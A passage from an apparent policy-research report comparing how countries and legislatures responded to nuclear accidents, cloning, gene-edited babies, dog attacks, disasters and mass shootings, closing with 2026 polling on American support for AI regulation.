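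Few countries passed a law like Germany's, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) observed a general rise in safety requirements worldwide, even in countries that went on to expand nuclear power. Regulators could already order safety improvements, so they did not need a new statute.

### Italy's vote and what happened later

Italy had closed its four reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, but Silvio Berlusconi's government planned to build new ones. Opponents submitted a petition for a referendum against the plan in January 2011, two months before Fukushima, according to Ballotpedia's *Italian Referendum on Nuclear Power Growth, 2011*. An Italian referendum of this kind can repeal a law without parliament's consent, but only if more than half of eligible voters take part. None had reached that turnout since 1995.

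After the accident, Berlusconi's government announced a moratorium on its nuclear plans, partly to avoid a referendum, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. On 1 June, Italy's top court let the vote go ahead. *Italy says no* (World Nuclear News, 2011) reports that turnout on 12 and 13 June was 54.79 percent and that 94.05 percent of voters rejected new reactors.

The accident probably swayed many voters, since polls after it put opposition at 70 percent, according to Kyodo News' *Italians reject resumption of nuclear plants in referendum* (2011). But the same referendum also covered water privatisation and ministers' immunity from prosecution, a highly controversial issue while Berlusconi was in office. Some people may have come out to vote against him, and opponents of nuclear power needed turnout more than extra votes.

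Italy has since reversed its decision. In September 2026 the Senate voted 81 to 51, with seven abstentions, to give final approval to a bill for a return to nuclear power. Giorgia Meloni's government justified the bill by citing rising demand for electricity, climate targets and insecure energy supplies since Russia invaded Ukraine (Zampano, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). The law does not authorise any reactor. It gives the government 12 months to write detailed rules (Pagella Politica, 2026, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*).

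Germany carried out its nuclear exit almost on schedule. In November 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, parliament let the last three plants run for a few extra months, and they shut on 15 April 2023. In March 2026, the far-right party AfD proposed restarting reactors, according to the Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026). That June, former plant managers and other experts wrote to the government that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

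A 2015 French law aimed to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from 75 to 50 percent by 2025, although Hoffman and Durlak found that worries about Fukushima had little to do with it. Parliament abandoned the target in 2023. Britain and the United States have continued to support new reactors.

Italy could reverse its policy with an ordinary law because the 2011 vote had only stopped plans for new plants. Germany closed working plants, and reopening them becomes harder each year as operators dismantle them. A law passed during an alarm can therefore have lasting effects if it destroys something expensive to replace, even when the public later changes its mind.

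### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997, scientists near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. Governments almost everywhere agreed that nobody should clone a human baby, but they differed in the laws they could pass.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty against human cloning for signature on 12 January 1998, less than eleven months after the announcement. It could move quickly because it had just finished a broader convention on human rights and biomedicine and could add the ban as a short protocol. The protocol forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another but lets each country decide what counts as a "human being", so governments that disagreed about embryos in laboratories could sign the same text. It took effect in March 2001 and binds only countries that ratify it, which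 Britain and Germany have not done.

Britain had regulated embryo research since 1990, under an Act that set up a licensing authority and banned keeping embryos in a laboratory beyond 14 days. Ministers believed that the Act already covered cloning. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, challenged this in the High Court, which ruled on 15 November 2001 that the Act did not cover cloning, because its definition of an embryo assumed fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. The ruling left Britain without a clear legal ban on cloning a baby.

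Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. It did not mention research. The Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's ruling in January 2002, so the gap the Act filled had lasted only two months. The law came four years and nine months after Dolly was announced, and the public was not especially alarmed in the autumn of 2001. The ruling made the gap in the law obvious, and the government had a Commons majority to close it.

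American politicians reacted within days of the announcement in 1997. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in March, and in June his bioethics commission recommended a national ban that would expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never passed a ban. Members disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to make cloned embryos for research and then destroy them. Supporters of medical research wanted to ban only the implanting of a cloned embryo. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban the research too, and would not vote for a law that let people create embryos as long as they destroyed them.

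Nearly everyone in Congress therefore wanted to ban cloned babies, but neither side would accept the other's version. In February 1998 supporters of a broad ban tried to bring it up for debate in the Senate and lost, 42 votes to 54. Researchers isolated human embryonic stem cells that November, which gave patients' groups more reason to defend the research. The House passed similar broad bans in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and in 2003, but the Senate never voted on them.

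The 1998 bill did not have even a simple majority in the Senate, so the 60-vote rule does not explain its failure. Veto points probably mattered more for the later bills, because the Senate could ignore a ban that the House had passed. The larger difference from Britain is that Parliament had settled the question of embryo research in 1990, so ministers in 2001 could ask for a narrow statute on cloned babies without reopening that argument. In the United States, the same narrow statute looked to many members of Congress like approval of the research.

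### China after the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting embryos used in research but carried no criminal penalties. The authorities stopped his work and investigated him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

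In December 2020, 25 months after the announcement, the national legislature made it a specific crime to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A provision in the new Civil Code, passed that May, had already required work on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest.

China did not legislate much faster than Britain had on cloning, even though China's legislature hardly ever rejects what the Communist Party leadership wants. Veto points alone therefore do not explain the pace. Chinese officials had less need of a quick statute because they could halt the research by order and punish He Jiankui under existing law. The new offence could wait for the next general revision of the criminal code. Britain already banned implanting gene-edited embryos, so it did not need a new law to respond.

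### Nuclear accidents and treaties

A treaty needs the agreement of many governments, so fast ones are rare. Governments adopted two within five months of the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. One obliges states to warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how states can ask for and give help. Governments adopted no treaty after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and after Fukushima they agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

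The Option Space, an online publication on AI geopolitics, examined these accidents to judge whether a warning shot from AI would lead to an international agreement. A warning shot, in debates on AI, is an event that makes a possible later catastrophe seem real. It concluded that agreement is more likely under five conditions:

1. A trusted body with technical expertise already exists and can bring governments together.
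2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' political interests point the same way.
5. A technical or policy remedy is ready.

The table applies the five conditions to four cases. The Option Space mentions Fukushima only briefly, which makes it a useful test.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 | COVID-19, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
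| Existing body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, disputed |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Shared interests | No | Yes | No | No |
| Remedy ready | For the United States only | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Non-binding plan | Treaty in 2025, after more than three years of talks |

Fukushima fits the pattern. But the first row is the same for every case, so these cases cannot show that an existing body matters. The Option Space argues that it does by imagining Chernobyl without the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters. The Soviet Union might have refused to attend a conference called by Western governments, but it already belonged to the IAEA, which had experts whom both sides trusted. The argument is plausible, though the treaty banning landmines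 took only 14 months in the 1990s, using improvised procedures outside the usual forum.

The WannaCry attack of 2017, a case from a different field, gives the condition some independent support. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says the attack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

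Chatham House has its own list of conditions that make lasting reform likely after a crisis. It also includes existing institutions and a clear account of the problem, but adds that the harm should fall equally on all major powers. Chernobyl does not meet this condition, because it hurt the Soviet Union most, contaminated much of Europe and barely touched the United States. Harm that crosses borders may therefore be enough if the country responsible has reasons to cooperate. The Soviet government had one, because it needed to regain some trust after hiding the accident for two days, until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation.

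What governments had to promise may matter more than either list suggests. Chernobyl exposed an obvious gap, since no general treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours. Filling it required almost nothing of governments, and the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on warnings and assistance in 1984 and 1985. Rules on how safely countries must run their reactors were much more intrusive, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers that subject in general terms, did not follow until 1994, eight years after the accident. By 2011 treaties on warning and assistance existed, so the harder question of reactor safety remained. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor design, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration instead.

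On this reading, the 1986 conventions came quickly because of both the disaster and the narrow remedy. The fifth condition in The Option Space is that a solution is available, but it would predict better if it also covered how much the solution would require governments to give up.

In response to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members inspect one another's plants and compare results. After Chernobyl, operators around the world used it as the model for an international association. So even an accident that leads to no treaty can produce an organisation that makes later cooperation easier.

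The Option Space chose well-known cases and drew its conditions from the same cases it uses to support them. It describes the result as a rough map, not a predictive model. Some of its classifications are debatable. For example, it does not count the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, which followed the SARS outbreak of 2003, as a new treaty, although the revised rules bind World Health Organization members. Counting it would make SARS another fairly quick success.

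### Dangerous dogs

A nuclear accident is so large that any government might feel obliged to respond. Dog attacks are much smaller events, but they can also put ministers under intense pressure. Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, compared then-recent policies on dangerous dogs in several West European countries. They found that in the right political conditions a single bite can leave ministers with a "forced choice", in which doing nothing is no longer realistic.

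Such a crisis may temporarily remove the usual obstacles to a new policy. Even so, Lodge and Hood looked closely at Britain and Germany and found that institutions still shaped the responses, so a crisis need not lead every government to much the same hasty ban.

In May 1991 a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford. The British government wrote a bill, the Commons passed it through all its stages in one day, and the Dangerous Dogs Act became law on 25 July, about ten weeks after the attack. It applied throughout Great Britain and singled out four types of dog.

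In Germany the states are responsible for public order. After two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in Hamburg in June 2000, the city, which is also a state, issued strict rules within days. Other states wrote their own. The federal parliament passed a law in April 2001, mainly to stop imports of certain breeds. In 2004 the Constitutional Court upheld the import ban but struck down a federal ban on breeding, because the states had authority over that subject. German officials acted at least as fast as British ones, but through separate state rules instead of one national statute.

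The later record of the British Act is poor. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991?* (Forster, 2024) notes that one court called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute" and that Parliament amended it in 1997 and 2014. Hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from 6.34 to 14.99 per 100,000 people between 1998 and 2018. Deaths in England and Wales averaged about three a year from 2001 to 2021, but ten people died in 2022. The Act did not solve the problem that had alarmed the public, but these figures do not show whether it prevented some attacks, because people also acquired many more dogs and nobody knows how many attacks the banned types would otherwise have caused.

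The hurried 1991 Act also allowed a quick response to the next alarm, because it let ministers add types of dog to the banned list by order, without a new Act. After several deaths that newspapers linked to the XL Bully, the prime minister promised in September 2023 to ban it, and the order followed within seven weeks. Banning particular types may or may not have been the best response.

### Limits of comparing countries

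Each comparison covers few countries. Germany in 2011 differed from France in its protest movement, election calendar, earlier phase-out law, renewable industry and dependence on reactors, and a comparison of two or three countries cannot separate five possible causes. Even the twelve democracies that Bernardi and colleagues studied are few for testing combinations of causes. Hoffman and Durlak also chose their countries partly because the responses diverged, which helps to explain Germany's response but does not show how often a foreign accident changes policy.

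A bigger difficulty is that the same event can cause more alarm in one country than in another. In the month after Fukushima, German papers ran 211 stories on what the accident meant for German plants, while French papers ran 50 on what it meant for French plants, according to a newspaper study that Hoffman and Durlak cite. Some of that gap reflects political differences that predate the accident, because German reporters could connect it to an existing domestic dispute about nuclear power. The coverage may therefore have helped cause Germany's nuclear exit, or it may mostly be a sign of the forces that produced it.

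Shocks also affect some countries more directly than others. The cloning of Dolly directly involved British scientists and regulators, and the gene-edited twins were born in China in breach of its guidelines. Fallout from Chernobyl reached German farms but not American ones. Comparisons work best when the countries are about equally distant from the event, as European countries were from Fukushima.

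Countries also do not decide in isolation. Merkel announced her final exit plan on 30 May 2011, two weeks before Italians voted, and Italian voters knew about it. If one country's decision influences another's, counting the two as separate evidence overstates the evidence.

As with recombinant DNA, counting only laws gives a poor picture of what governments did. Balleisen and colleagues describe responses ranging from cosmetic gestures to reorganised agencies and tighter standards. France's hardened safety core cost its nuclear operators a great deal but needed no new statute, while Italy's referendum closed no reactors because none were running.

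## Statistical studies of disasters, votes and bills

Some researchers have counted hearings, bills, votes and laws over decades, which gives them many more cases than a comparison of a few countries would. Most of the events they study are natural disasters, shootings and industrial accidents, so their findings apply only partly to new technology. They also measure different stages of the response, from news stories to hearings, bills and laws, and an increase at one stage does not guarantee an increase at the next.

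### Earthquakes, hurricanes and organised experts

Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster*, which set out his definition of focusing events, compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his model, which he explained in the lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005), attention to a disaster depends on five things: press coverage, deaths and damage, the size of the area affected, the number of groups that speak up, and those groups' attitude to existing policy.

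According to Reda in *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, Birkland did not find that officials felt more pressure after disasters that affected more people. Even when the damage is equal, earthquakes create more pressure to reduce future damage, while hurricanes mostly lead to spending on clean-up and relief.

Birkland's main explanation is that earthquakes have organised experts, while hurricanes had "no discernible advocacy coalition". Seismologists founded a society in 1906, and structural engineers organised as a profession in the following decades. The National Academy of Sciences studied the huge 1964 Alaska earthquake in detail, and people began to propose a national earthquake policy. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, and Senator Cranston of California kept attention on the subject, and Congress passed the National Earthquake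 Hazards Reduction Act in 1977. Congress did not create a similar programme for wind damage until 2004.

Congressional testimony followed the same pattern. Witnesses who spoke about a particular earthquake mostly discussed relief, but those who spoke about earthquakes in general discussed the national programme for reducing damage. Hurricane witnesses discussed relief in both situations. The earthquake experts resembled Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, except that they kept Congress interested between disasters as well as after them.

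Birkland lists other differences that could explain the gap. People dread earthquakes more because nobody can forecast them, whereas a hurricane gives people time to leave. Large earthquakes have struck California repeatedly, while hurricanes hit scattered places. Engineers can strengthen buildings against earthquakes, but reducing hurricane damage often means unpopular limits on where people may build. With only two hazards to compare, Birkland could not tell how much each difference mattered.

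Hurricane Andrew, which struck southern Florida in 1992, is a partial exception. The state then changed its building code, set up a fund for catastrophic losses and later began spending $10 million a year to reduce damage. According to Birkland, no other hurricane had influenced state policy as much as the major earthquakes had. Andrew was unusually destructive and exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement, so a large enough disaster can sometimes make up for weak organisation.

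Birkland (1998) pointed out in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that groups also try to keep an issue from growing. This matters more for technological accidents than for weather disasters, because a company usually has something to lose. People variously blamed the Exxon Valdez spill on an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. All of these explanations left out the oil industry's general practices.

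Birkland's evidence is stronger on attention than on laws. He matches California's earthquake laws to the events before them, linking two to the Long Beach earthquake of 1933 and four to the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. Because his list starts from the laws, it leaves out earthquakes that led to none. Some matches are also loose, since he links two of California's 1986 laws to an earthquake in Mexico City.

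### Competing news as a natural experiment

The worst disasters get the most coverage and also need the most help, so a government may help the victims of well-covered disasters even if the coverage does not affect its decision. Officials may also alert reporters to disasters they already plan to respond to.

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, avoided this problem by looking at unrelated news. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims received no US government relief. A similar storm that killed 250 people in India about a year earlier had made the evening news. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, and its victims received relief.

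Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same effect in 5,212 natural disasters that struck 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10 percent of them, and the federal Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 percent. The researchers measured competition for airtime by whether the Olympic Games took place just after the disaster and by "news pressure", the number of minutes the evening news spent on its top three stories, averaged over the next 40 days. Once they allowed for the season and the year, neither measure should have been related to how badly a disaster hurt people.

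For every 2.4 extra minutes that the networks spent on their top three stories, a disaster was about 4 percentage points less likely to make the news and 3 points less likely to receive relief. If other news affects relief only by crowding out coverage of the disaster, coverage raises the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points (3 ÷ 4 = 0.75). Eisensee and Strömberg, who also use the Olympics and control for the numbers of people killed and affected, estimate 68 points.

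This large effect applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks cover on a slow news day and skip on a busy one. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters receive relief anyway and the mildest almost never do.

The estimate of 68 points is also imprecise, with a plausible range from about 20 points to the maximum possible. Because a big story might distract officials as well as reporters, Eisensee and Strömberg repeated the analysis without the four Olympics that had caused political disputes and, separately, without the busiest third of each year's news. The results held up. They could not tell whether coverage worked by stirring up voters, by offering politicians good publicity or by persuading officials that Americans cared about the disaster.

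Approving relief is also far easier than passing a law. One ambassador could declare a disaster, which until 2002 released up to $25,000, whereas a bill in Congress can be blocked at about eleven points. The results are strong evidence that attention changes what officials do when one person can act, but weaker evidence about legislatures.

The type of harm also affects coverage. A drought has to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of making the news as a volcanic eruption that kills one. A technology that does its damage slowly, as CFCs did, may also get less coverage than one that does sudden damage.

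A disaster can also draw attention away from Congress. *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan, 2018) used such distractions to study how members vote when the public is not watching. Right after a natural disaster, members became more likely to take the positions of their special-interest donors, according to the American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025). This fits Culpepper's argument that business influence grows as salience falls. It also suggests that alarm about one danger can help lobbyists get their way on another.

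### Mass shootings and state gun bills

The clearest evidence on how a sudden event affects legislatures comes from a study of gun laws, though guns are not a new technology. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected every gun bill they could identify in the 50 states from 1990 to 2014. They defined a mass shooting as one in which the shooter killed at least four people, at least three of whom were not the shooter's relatives or romantic partners. They excluded gang, drug and other crime-related killings. These shootings caused about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths.

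The method is to compare the change in the number of gun bills in a state that has had a shooting with the change in similar states that have not. If gun bills rise from 20 to 25 in the state with the shooting and from 20 to 22 in the others, the comparison suggests that two of the five extra bills would have appeared anyway and that the shooting accounts for three. This works only if shootings occur more or less at random. Luca and colleagues tested 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, and only unemployment was associated with a higher chance of a shooting. They also assigned invented shootings to states at random 1,000 times and found that these had no effect.

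A real mass shooting led to about 15 percent more gun bills in that state in the following year. The totals show what this means in practice:

- The 50 states over 25 years make 1,250 state-years.
- Legislators introduced 20,409 gun bills, or 16.3 per state per year.
- Legislatures enacted 3,199 gun laws, or 2.6 per state per year.
- An increase of 15 percent is therefore about 2.4 extra bills.

Roughly one gun bill in six became law (3,199 ÷ 20,409 = 16 percent). If the 2.4 extra bills after each shooting had passed at the same rate, they would have added about two laws for every five shootings. The estimated increase was smaller, about one law for every five shootings (9 percent), and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

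Mass shootings also explain only a small share of all gun bills. About 12 percent of state-years, or roughly 150, had a mass shooting. At 2.4 extra bills each, these state-years account for about 360 bills, or less than 2 percent of the total. The method cannot detect a response that was equally strong in every state, so this estimate would leave out any such response to the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, one of the five most covered.

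Luca and colleagues estimate that one death in a mass shooting leads to as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. They caution that this number is imprecise and that the two groups of victims differ in other ways.

Attention is the most likely reason for the difference. Each hour of gun-related coverage on the network evening news in the ten days after a shooting was associated with 13 percent more bills. When the researchers controlled for coverage, the estimated effect of a shooting fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. However, shootings that kill more people get more coverage, so the effects of coverage and deaths are hard to separate.

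### Which party passes the laws

Luca and colleagues hired eight people to read summaries of the laws and judge whether each law made guns easier or harder to obtain. Two people read each summary, without knowing the state, the year or the purpose of the study. They agreed on 52 percent of the laws, classifying 872 as tightening restrictions and 312 as loosening them. The results depended on which party controlled the state legislature.

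| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | Up 48% | Up 11%, not significant |
| Gun laws enacted | Up 32% | Up 7%, not significant |
| Laws that loosen restrictions | Up 115% | Down, not significant |
| Laws that tighten restrictions | No significant change | No significant change |

The 115 percent increase amounts to few extra laws because such laws were rare. The average state enacted about 0.25 laws a year that both readers classified as loosening restrictions, so the increase is about 0.3 of a law (0.25 × 1.15), or one extra law for every three or four shootings. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Republican legislatures pass more of these laws to begin with and the count excludes laws the readers disagreed about, which were nearly half of all gun laws.

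Shootings may still have led to some tighter laws, even though there was no statistically significant rise in them. For Democratic legislatures, the estimate is close to zero, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third. Shootings that killed ten or more people led to more tightening laws under both parties, but that result comes from only 11 state-years. The difference between the parties in the total number of laws enacted was also not statistically significant.

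Luca and colleagues suggest that parties use sudden attention to promote issues on which their voters already trust them. During these years, supporters of gun rights were better organised than their opponents and more likely to write letters or give money. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Some Republican legislators also argued that armed teachers would make schools safer, and Florida and Texas expanded programmes to arm teachers after school shootings in 2018.

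The researchers could not tell whether legislators were following their own beliefs or pressure from voters. They looked for evidence of pressure by estimating gun ownership from the share of suicides that involved a gun, but estimated ownership did not explain the change in laws.

Like the Uber crash in Arizona, a shooting therefore gave legislators a reason to act but did not determine what they did. With guns, however, a party that controlled the legislature could pass the laws it preferred.

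### House votes after five disasters

Congress usually needs support from both parties, and its members can vote for a response while fighting over how strict it should be. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, studied how individual House members voted after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Exxon Valdez, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. On average, members became less willing to vote for environmental protection, the opposite of what Kahn expected.

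The data cover 380 House votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, considered important and for which it decided which side was pro-environment. Kahn identified 15 votes linked to one of the five disasters and held soon after it. He compared each member's choices on those 15 with the same member's choices on other environmental votes in the same year. This prevents members who always vote with environmentalists from distorting the result.

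Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on votes linked to a disaster, and 2.1 points more likely to miss those votes, compared with a usual absence rate of 9.8 percent. Some may have preferred to avoid an unpopular vote while the public was paying attention.

Kahn attributes the result mainly to the bills rather than to a change in members' views. In *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a summary of the work from his university, he argues that a disaster gives environmentalists "the upper hand", so they propose stricter laws than usual, and moderates refuse to go that far. Sponsors of the disaster bills had voted with environmentalists 73 percent of the time over their careers, compared with 57 percent for sponsors of other bills. In the years for which Kahn had data on sponsors, the disaster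 effect was 3.3 points, but it fell to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for the sponsor's voting record.

This evidence is indirect, because a sponsor's record is only a rough guide to how strict a bill is. But the explanation fits the Senate debate over recombinant DNA, when scientists who might have accepted a milder bill opposed Edward Kennedy's strict one.

### Members who moved the other way

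The average combines very different results for individual disasters. After Love Canal, members were 15.1 percentage points more likely to take the pro-environment side than on other environmental votes that year. After Chernobyl they were 27 points less likely to do so. Members from the Northeast became more supportive after both Love Canal and Bhopal. On the Bhopal vote, Democrats moved 6.5 points towards the environmental side and Republicans 16.1 points away from it.

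Corporate money also mattered. Kahn estimates that after a disaster, members who received no corporate campaign contributions were 5.7 points more likely to support the environmental side. Each additional 10 percentage points in the corporate share of a member's contributions reduced that support by 7.5 points. The two effects cancel out at a corporate share of about 8 percent (5.7 ÷ 7.5 × 10), and above that share the estimates imply a shift away from regulation. Kahn could match only about half of the members to contribution records, and companies may give to members who would have opposed strict rules anyway.

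The subject of a vote may matter more than the disaster that preceded it. Of the 15 votes, seven concerned nuclear power, and the environmental side lost six of them. It won seven of the other eight, which concerned toxic waste, chemical emissions and oil spills. One of those wins, by 212 votes to 211 in December 1985, created a public register of companies' toxic emissions. Some of the average decline may therefore reflect the House's long-standing support for nuclear power rather than a general reaction to disasters.

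Support for nuclear power also persisted in the House. In 1975 the House rejected an amendment that would have removed the limit on how much the industry had to pay after an accident, and in 1987 it rejected a similar one. Of the roughly 130 members who voted on both amendments, 25 switched to opposing the stricter rule and only five switched to supporting it, despite the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl between the votes.

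Kahn's 15 votes also leave out near-unanimous votes, because the League rarely scores them. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the House passed its oil spill bill 375 to 5, but the analysis includes only four closer votes on amendments. It also leaves out the House's 350 to 10 vote after Three Mile Island to spend $5 million more on training inspectors. Members who voted against the strictest version of a law often voted for the law itself, so Kahn's result does not mean that disasters made legislation less likely. Kahn points out that regulation did not shrink after any of the five disasters.

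The size of the new programmes varied much more than the votes did. By 2000 the EPA had spent about $30 billion on Superfund, while in 2004 the division that ran the register of toxic emissions had a budget of $6.6 million. Kahn suggests that Superfund grew so large because the country had thousands of abandoned waste sites and often nobody left to fine for them. The government could regulate a small number of nuclear plants, or threaten oil companies with penalties, at much lower cost.

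*Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* used federal disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014 to compare members of Congress whose districts a hurricane had hit with other members. In the year after the hurricane, the affected members were more likely to support bills for stricter environmental regulation, and the change lasted. It came mainly from experienced members with safe seats and strong environmental records. Kahn compared bills rather than members, so the two results can both be right. In both studies, the members who became more supportive tended to be sympathetic already.

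### Fifteen communities after extreme weather

Local governments can often act without waiting for a legislature. Oregon State University's *Natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change* describes a study by Leanne Giordono, Hilary Boudet and Alexander Gard-Murray. They chose 15 extreme weather events that hit American communities between March 2012 and June 2017 and checked whether each community had changed its policies to prepare for climate change. Because they started with the events, their sample includes communities that made no such changes.

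Communities planned ahead only after an event with serious consequences, especially deaths, but such an event was not enough by itself. The researchers found two combinations of conditions that led to new policies. Democratic communities adopted them after a severe event if local news coverage focused on it, while Republican communities did so if the area had also recently had other unusual weather. Repeated experience may have persuaded people who would have dismissed a single event as bad luck.

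The sample is small for this kind of analysis. The two combinations involve four conditions: severity, local politics, news coverage and earlier weather. If each is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations but only 15 communities, so at least one combination has no example. One misclassified community could change the result. The study also concerns local planning, which faces fewer veto points than a state or federal law.

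Deaths can matter even though Birkland found that the number of people affected did not matter as expected, because the two are different measures. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a tenfold increase in deaths raised a disaster's chance of television coverage by about 10 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in people affected raised it by only 3. A flood that damages 10,000 homes may therefore get less attention than one that kills a dozen people. If the same holds for new technology, products that kill a few people in an obvious way would be more likely to prompt laws than products that do minor harm to millions.

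### From attention to enactment

Attention led to more legislative activity in almost every study. Mass shootings led to more bills, and disasters led to more hearings. Kahn counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in hearings during the 1979–80 Congress, but only three during the 1987–88 Congress. The response usually came quickly and then faded, as Downs would have predicted.

The evidence on enactment is thinner, but it suggests that a legislature's response to the attention depends largely on who holds power. The best support comes from Luca and colleagues, who found that similar shootings had different effects under Republican and Democratic legislatures. The 15 communities also followed different routes depending on their politics. The 15 House votes Kahn studied cannot test the effect of party control, because Democrats held the majority throughout, but they suggest that the sponsor's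 ambitions and members' ties to companies affected how much support a bill received.

Party control may matter less for a new technology than for guns. American parties had fixed positions on guns long before 1990, but they may have no settled view of a technology that few voters have thought about. A committee chair, a regulator or an organised group of experts may then matter most, as in Birkland's account of earthquakes. An early disaster might also push the parties into opposing positions, which would make the next law harder to pass.

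None of these studies directly measures the time from event to law. Luca and colleagues counted laws enacted in the year after a shooting, so their results would not include slower responses. With a one-year window, the Oil Pollution Act, which took nearly 17 months, might have counted as no response.

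## Polls, experiments and elections: does inaction cost votes?

The study of state gun laws could not establish whether legislators who acted after a shooting were following their own beliefs or responding to voters. Voters' views put pressure on legislators who expect to lose votes by doing nothing. Campaigners often cite polls as evidence of that pressure, but polls tend not to separate three things. A person can agree that the government should regulate a technology without thinking it one of the country's main problems, and can think it a main problem without voting differently because of it. American opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026 shows how much the three can differ.

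### Agreement, priority and votes

Large majorities of Americans want rules for AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Support was high in both parties in a 2025 Gallup survey, where 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

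Far fewer people think of AI when nobody has mentioned it. For *Most Important Problem*, Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. About 1 percent named technology in August and September 2026, up from less than half a percent in each of the previous three months. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration. Some people worried about AI may have answered "jobs" or "the environment", but only 1 percent gave each of those answers. The September interviews began on the first of the month, so they would have missed any rise in concern later in the autumn.

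In May 2026, almost nobody named technology to Gallup, but 77 percent of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Both results are probably accurate. The Fox question measures how people judge AI once it is mentioned, while Gallup's comes closer to measuring salience.

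Polls on voting are the least reliable of the three kinds of evidence. The consumer group Public Citizen lists an older poll in which 76 percent of voters preferred a local candidate who supports regulating AI. Such a question leaves out everything else voters know about the candidates, above all their party. A Republican who wants more AI regulation may still not vote for a Democrat to get it.

### Why 90 percent support can produce no law

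"Guardrails" can mean rules against deepfakes, protection for workers or a halt to the most powerful systems, so people who want different laws can all say yes to them. Support shrinks when pollsters offer a choice. *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll in which the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8 and beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. Government-led standards beat company-led ones by 62 to 24.

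Sixty-two percent is still a comfortable majority, so vagueness explains only part of the inaction. Congress failed to ban human cloning even though nearly every member opposed cloned babies, because members disagreed about what the law should say. Pollsters rarely ask about the points that split negotiators, such as whether a federal law should override state laws.

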